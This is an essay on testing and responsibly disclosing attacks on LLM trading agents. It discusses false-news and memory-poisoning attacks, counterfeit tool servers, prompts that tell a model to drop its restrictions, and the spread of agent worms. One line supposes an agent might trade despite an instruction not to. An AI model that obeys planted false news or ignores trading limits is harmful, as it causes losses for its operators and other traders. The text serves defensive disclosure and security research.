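RTS 6 defines the live environment broadly, including the order connection, market data, databases and risk controls. For an LLM agent, the tester should also keep the agent's test memory separate from its live memory. If she plants a false report about a company in a test and the agent later trades with the same memory, it may treat the report as true in the live market. She should also remove the passwords for the real brokerage account from the test system, because the model might not follow an instruction not to trade.

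Silent operation, in which the agent runs on the live market data and databases but the firm blocks its orders, probably doesn't meet the EU requirement for a separate environment. One wrong setting could let the orders through, so a firm should use silent operation only after the agent has passed its offline tests, and should first send a harmless order to a fake exchange to confirm that the block works.

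## How researchers disclose attacks on trading agents

A test that never touches a live system can still do harm if readers can use the published results to attack agents that trade real money. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to publish and whom to tell first. People who find ordinary software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell those who can fix the flaw, give them an agreed or stated amount of time, and then publish. This works for some weaknesses in trading agents but not all.

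### What researchers have released so far

The main attack papers differ widely in what they made public.

| Paper | What the researchers released | What they held back | Whom they say they notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, FARSIGHT | Rating rules, every rating with its reasons, prompts for the literature analysis | Attack code, attack texts and market-moving content | First authors of all 15 designs, before submission |
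| Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes* | 12 of 62 false news templates, the test agent's full prompt, a procedure for choosing an attack | Methods tuned to a particular model | Nobody, in the ethics section |
| Liu and colleagues, AutoRedTrader | Prompt templates for falsifying news and biasing the agent | Nothing specific, though they discourage live use | Nobody, in the ethics statement |
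| Na and colleagues, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* | Data, code and a list of the attack texts | Details that nobody needs to reproduce the results | Nobody, in the ethics statement |
| Yan and colleagues, TradeTrap | Code | Unclear | Unclear |

FARSIGHT comes closest to coordinated disclosure. Wang and Saxena sent each first author their ratings of that author's design, with reasons. Only StockAgent's first author replied, acknowledging that the team hadn't considered these issues and promising to improve the system. Wang and Saxena also confirmed the flaws in released code by reading it, without exploiting them.

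Some of those flaws are ordinary bugs that a maintainer could fix. Four releases save text to the agent's memory without checking it, and in TradingAgents the model's output can be mistaken for a real entry in the log of past decisions. But the disclosure statement contains no deadline for repairs, and the first author of a paper can't reach everyone who has already copied the code.

Wang and Saxena argue that their paper adds little for an attacker, partly because the designs are prototypes that can't send orders and partly because securities law already prohibits the attacks. The first reason is fairly good, but it stops applying once somebody adds code to send orders. The second is weak because outlawing fraud doesn't make instructions for it less useful to a criminal.

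The ethics section of *Fake News, Real Crashes* doesn't mention notifying any broker, model developer or data supplier. Wang and Saxena attacked their own small agent on historical data, so they had no flaw in a broker's product to report. But they also found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic traded on invented stories, and they could have told those companies.

The researchers defend publishing the paper because anyone can post a false story without access to a model, capital or expertise, while defenders lack a reproducible way to measure the problem. Their results partly undercut this defense, because a story's success can depend on small signs of credibility. Without the paper, a criminal could still write false news but would have to find out by trial and error which details matter.

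AutoRedTrader's release gives an attacker more practical help. Liu and colleagues publish long, reusable prompts for turning real financial news into false news, with separate prompts for altering figures, causes and time periods. Some also instruct the rewriting model to set aside its usual restrictions. The researchers "strongly discourage" use in live trading or on social media, but this won't stop anyone who already intends to commit fraud.

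Na and colleagues write that they disclose attack mechanisms only as needed to reproduce their findings. But reproduction requires the exact attack texts, the data and the code, all of which they provide, so this limit excludes very little.

Yan and colleagues made TradeTrap's code public and named AI-Trader, NoFX and ValueCell as examples of the designs they studied. Most of their attacks require access to the operator's files, instructions or tools, so the code is less useful to someone who can only post false news. But one attack relies on the agent accepting data from a counterfeit tool server without checking its source. The maintainers of such agents could add that check, so this weakness is a good candidate for reporting to them privately before publication.

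### The usual rules for software flaws

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how companies should receive reports of flaws and publish advice for users. It sets no universal deadline for disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find flaws work with software companies, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may change the date in special cases, such as when criminals are already using the flaw.

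Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team normally waits 30 days after the release so that users can install it. For a flaw reported on 1 March, CERT/CC would normally publish on 15 April, and Project Zero on 30 May if no fix had appeared. If the company released a fix on 20 May, Project Zero would hold the details until 19 June.

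A fixed disclosure date puts pressure on a company that might otherwise delay indefinitely. It also spares the researcher from negotiating each extension with a company that would prefer to keep the flaw secret.

Leading academic security conferences have adopted similar rules. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects researchers to avoid needless harm to users of a vulnerable system and considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication acceptable. USENIX Security requires authors to discuss ethics and to explain what data and code they will share. These two requirements can conflict, because the data and code that make an attack easiest to reproduce may also make it easiest to misuse.

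Computer security has a fairly clear norm for disclosing flaws that have a known owner and a possible fix. Trading-agent researchers who find such a flaw have little reason to invent a new procedure.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Many weaknesses in AI systems don't look like software bugs, so a company's reporting page may cover faults in its website or app but have no category for a model that treats false financial news as true. A tester who investigates the model may also violate the company's terms of service and lose her account.

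*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by proposing standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for testers. It also calls on AI companies to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and legally protect people who test in good faith. Finally, it proposes shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company affected by the flaw. The shared infrastructure is especially relevant to trading agents, because a false story that deceives one model may also deceive models from other companies.

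Legal protection for testers, known as a safe harbour, is spreading. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability reporting programmes for other firms, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A firm that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over that testing.

A broker that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue a tester or close her account, but it can't permit her to manipulate the market or cause losses for other traders. She would still need to run the attack offline, or on an account and feed that nobody else uses.

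From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation. The rule covers software sold in the EU, which could include a trading agent sold as an app. It doesn't require academics to report new attacks, and a news story that fools an agent might not count as a vulnerability in the product.

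### Weaknesses without one owner or a complete fix

When many agents share a weakness, researchers often don't know whom to tell. Of the 15 designs in FARSIGHT, 14 read news and 12 run on models from the GPT-4 family. Suppose a false report on a free news site makes thousands of these agents sell. The site could verify its contributors, the model developer could train the model to be more cautious, the agent's designer could require a second source, and the broker could cap sales. Each could also reasonably say the problem lies with one of the others.

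Wang and Saxena compare three kinds of spreading failure. Patching the flaw used by a traditional computer worm protects a computer from that worm. A worm that spreads among LLM agents exploits their tendency to follow instructions, and no known defence stops this completely. According to one study they cite, attackers who adapted to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a market crash there may be nothing to patch, because each agent reacts sensibly to a misleading price or report.

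Their model of an agent worm shows why a partial fix is hard to judge. Suppose k agents read each message, and each one follows it and passes it on with probability p. One compromised agent then produces an average of R new ones:

R = k × p

The probability q that the spread dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of:

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

The spread can continue indefinitely only if R, the average number of readers who pass on each message, is above 1. Wang and Saxena estimate p, the chance that a reader passes the message on, from LivePI, a test of planted instructions in which the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them 10.7% of the time. With 10 readers per message, R is 1.07 and the chance of a lasting outbreak is 14%. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. They treat 10.7% as an upper estimate because an agent that follows an instruction may still not pass it on.

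If a developer halves p but the platform doubles the number of readers, R stays the same. A finder who notifies only the model developer may therefore miss the company best able to contain the attack, such as the operator of a message board that many agents read. A false news item can reach every agent that follows the feed without any agent passing it on.

This makes it hard to wait for a fix before publishing. Wang and Saxena suggest in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that agents act only on claims the company has signed, but the infrastructure for this doesn't exist yet. A cap on how much one unverified report can change an agent's holdings would be quicker to introduce. It seems more sensible to give firms a fixed period to limit the damage than to wait for a model that no false story can deceive.

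Researchers can have even less time to act on flaws in live blockchain contracts. When the agents in the SCONE-bench study found a flaw that put other people's money at risk, Xiao and colleagues worked with the Security Alliance, a group that helps respond to crypto thefts, to protect it. A 90-day wait would have been useless for the other flaw they found, which a thief used within days. Many such contracts can't be changed after launch, so protecting users may mean moving their money before anyone publishes the flaw.

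Xiao and colleagues published the benchmark itself. That is easier to justify because thieves had already stolen from the contracts in it, but the same material could help someone train an agent to steal from other contracts.

### When the finder can trade first

Publishing a weakness in a trading agent can also move prices. If researchers report that customers of a particular broker can lose money because of a fake headline, the broker's shares may fall. If they name a small company whose shares many agents hold, they tell manipulators which stock to target.

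If a paper's examples include a false statement about a real company, a news-collecting program might pick it up from the paper's web page and pass it to an agent as news. The templates that Wang and Saxena print avoid this because they replace the company's name with a placeholder or a general phrase. Their tests used 15 real stocks, but they make clear that the events are invented and that the results describe their agent, not the companies.

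Someone who finds a vulnerability can trade before publishing it and profit from the price move that follows. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for betting that share prices will fall, without first telling the manufacturer, and agreed to be paid partly from the profits. Muddy Waters took a short position and published its report on 25 August. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day.

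MedSec argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and that a private report would have achieved little. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned some of the evidence. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed vulnerabilities in St. Jude's home transmitter, and the company released a fix.

MedSec's approach got attention, and a share of trading profits can pay for research that nobody else will fund. But the approach also rewards researchers for exaggerating a flaw and for publishing when the price will fall furthest, even if waiting a few more weeks would make users safer. Patients couldn't get rid of their heart devices as easily as shareholders could sell their stock.

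A similar trade against a broker might be legal in the United States. Insider-trading law there usually requires the breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and an outsider who finds a flaw through her own lawful research often owes the company no such duty. But if she posts a false report to make agents trade, she is manipulating the market.

Researchers who study trading agents can also profit by trading against them. Wang and Saxena point out that an agent that trades options by fixed rules may be the only visible buyer in a thinly traded contract. Someone who has learned its rules can predict its next order and take the other side at a good price. A tester learns these rules in her work and could trade on them without publishing anything, so a declaration of interests in the eventual paper wouldn't reveal the trades.

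The amounts could be large if agents control large accounts. In the tests in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one false item made the agent commit about $16,000, or 80% of its buying power. A thousand such agents would place about $16 million of predictable orders. Robinhood's agentic accounts are much smaller, and a thousand of them would place less than $2 million even if they used all their money. That could still move the price of a small stock.

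FINRA Rule 5280 is a partial model for handling this conflict. It prohibits brokers from adjusting their own positions in a security because they know a research report on it is coming. The rule doesn't apply to university researchers, but a team could similarly agree not to trade the broker's shares, the stocks in the test or related options from the day they find the weakness until some time after publication.

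### The case for full release

The strongest reason to publish everything is that it lets other researchers check the work. Small details can decide the result, as with the labelled false news that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored, and readers can't check those details if they have only the success rates. Even FARSIGHT's release is incomplete. Its listed contents include the ratings but not the simulated market, so anyone checking the crash results may have to rebuild the market from the paper.

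Publication can also force companies to act. Fifteen emails received only one reply, which suggests that private notice alone may change little. But publicity works only if it puts pressure on people who can fix the weakness, and it is less effective when five companies can each blame another.

Those who favour full release also argue that criminals can already write false news. This is true of a single crude hoax, but the argument is less convincing for a program that writes many versions, keeps those that changed an agent's decisions and learns from the results. Liu and colleagues have only weak evidence that this feedback makes their attack more successful, but if it does, the feedback is the part of the program that saves an attacker the most work.

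### The case for holding material back

Wang and Saxena estimate that a false post costs less than a cent, however many agents read it. An attacker needs money and a brokerage account to profit from the resulting trades, but not to cause the losses, so someone who only wants to damage a company needs neither.

Researchers also have a scientific reason to withhold some examples, because later models may recognise published ones from their training data. An unpublished set would remain useful for longer, and researchers could replace it when it leaked.

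If researchers keep their example reports secret, outsiders have to trust the results. A test server would reduce this problem by running other researchers' agents or defences on the secret reports and returning the results. Reviewers could inspect the reports under a confidentiality agreement.

Wang and Saxena's proposed evaluation harness already contains most of what such a server would need. It has a fixed set of attacks, a fixed set of ordinary news and a fixed definition of a false alarm. They would count a filter as a real improvement if it halved the attack success rate while disrupting at most 5% of runs with genuine news. A developer could test a filter this way without seeing the wording of any attack.

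It seems right to publish methods, definitions, failed attacks and results in full, because keeping them secret mainly protects weak research. There is a stronger case for withholding tools that improve attacks automatically and the most effective attack wording, as long as independent researchers can still test them. Researchers should also publish enough about the weakness for ordinary owners to decide whether to keep using their agents.

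### One finding, item by item

Suppose a university team finds that invented reports of factory fires make agents built on three leading models sell in 90% of runs, compared with 5% for true reports of minor accidents. The team traces the danger to three weaknesses. A free news feed publishes press releases from accounts it hasn't verified. A popular open-source agent keeps each report in memory even after a correction. The models also give the reports much more weight when they follow a particular format.

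The team has built a program that rewrites a report until an agent sells. It has also compiled a list of small companies in which agents appear to hold many shares. The table shows one reasonable way to divide this material.

| Item | Affected firms | Vetted researchers | Public | Established norm or proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified accounts on the feed | Full details to the feed's operator at once | After the fix or 90 days | After the fix or 90 days | Norm |
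| Fault in the agent's memory | Full details to its maintainers at once | After the fix or 90 days | After the fix or 90 days | Norm |
| Models' trust in the format | Examples and results to model developers and brokers at once | Examples under a confidentiality agreement | The general finding after 90 days, without the best wording | Early notice is a norm, withholding the wording is a proposal |
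| Test method, definitions and results | With the first report | At publication | At publication | Norm |
| Program that improves the reports | Results for their own systems | Supervised use on the team's server | A general description | Proposal |
| List of small companies | To the regulator, and to brokers only for their own customers' holdings | No | No | Proposal |
| The team's financial interests | With the first report | At publication | At publication | Declaring them is a norm, a trading ban is a proposal |

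The flaws in the first two rows are straightforward to disclose because each has an owner who can repair it. The team should give the owner a harmless test that shows whether the repair works. For the memory fault, the test could be a report about a fictional company followed by a correction. The maintainers should also publish a warning for people who run copied versions, because an update to the original won't reach them.

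The models' trust in the format is harder to fix. The developers may improve their models within 90 days but are unlikely to remove the weakness. The team should still publish the general finding after that period, with practical advice such as capping how much an agent can sell on one unconfirmed report. If somebody starts using the attack, the team should warn the public earlier, even if the full paper isn't ready.

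Notifying more firms makes a fix more likely but also gives more people a chance to trade on the information. Researchers should therefore tell a broker's security staff, not its trading desk, and send each firm only what it needs. A confidentiality agreement also helps, because under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, someone who agrees to keep information confidential can take on a duty of trust, which makes trading on it legally riskier.

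Someone also has to decide who counts as a vetted researcher. The team could require a named project, a university or company that takes responsibility for it, and a promise not to run the attack on public feeds. If the team decides alone, it could exclude critics or rivals who might find mistakes in its work. A separate committee would be fairer, and could include someone from an industry body such as FS-ISAC, which financial firms already use to share information about cyber threats.
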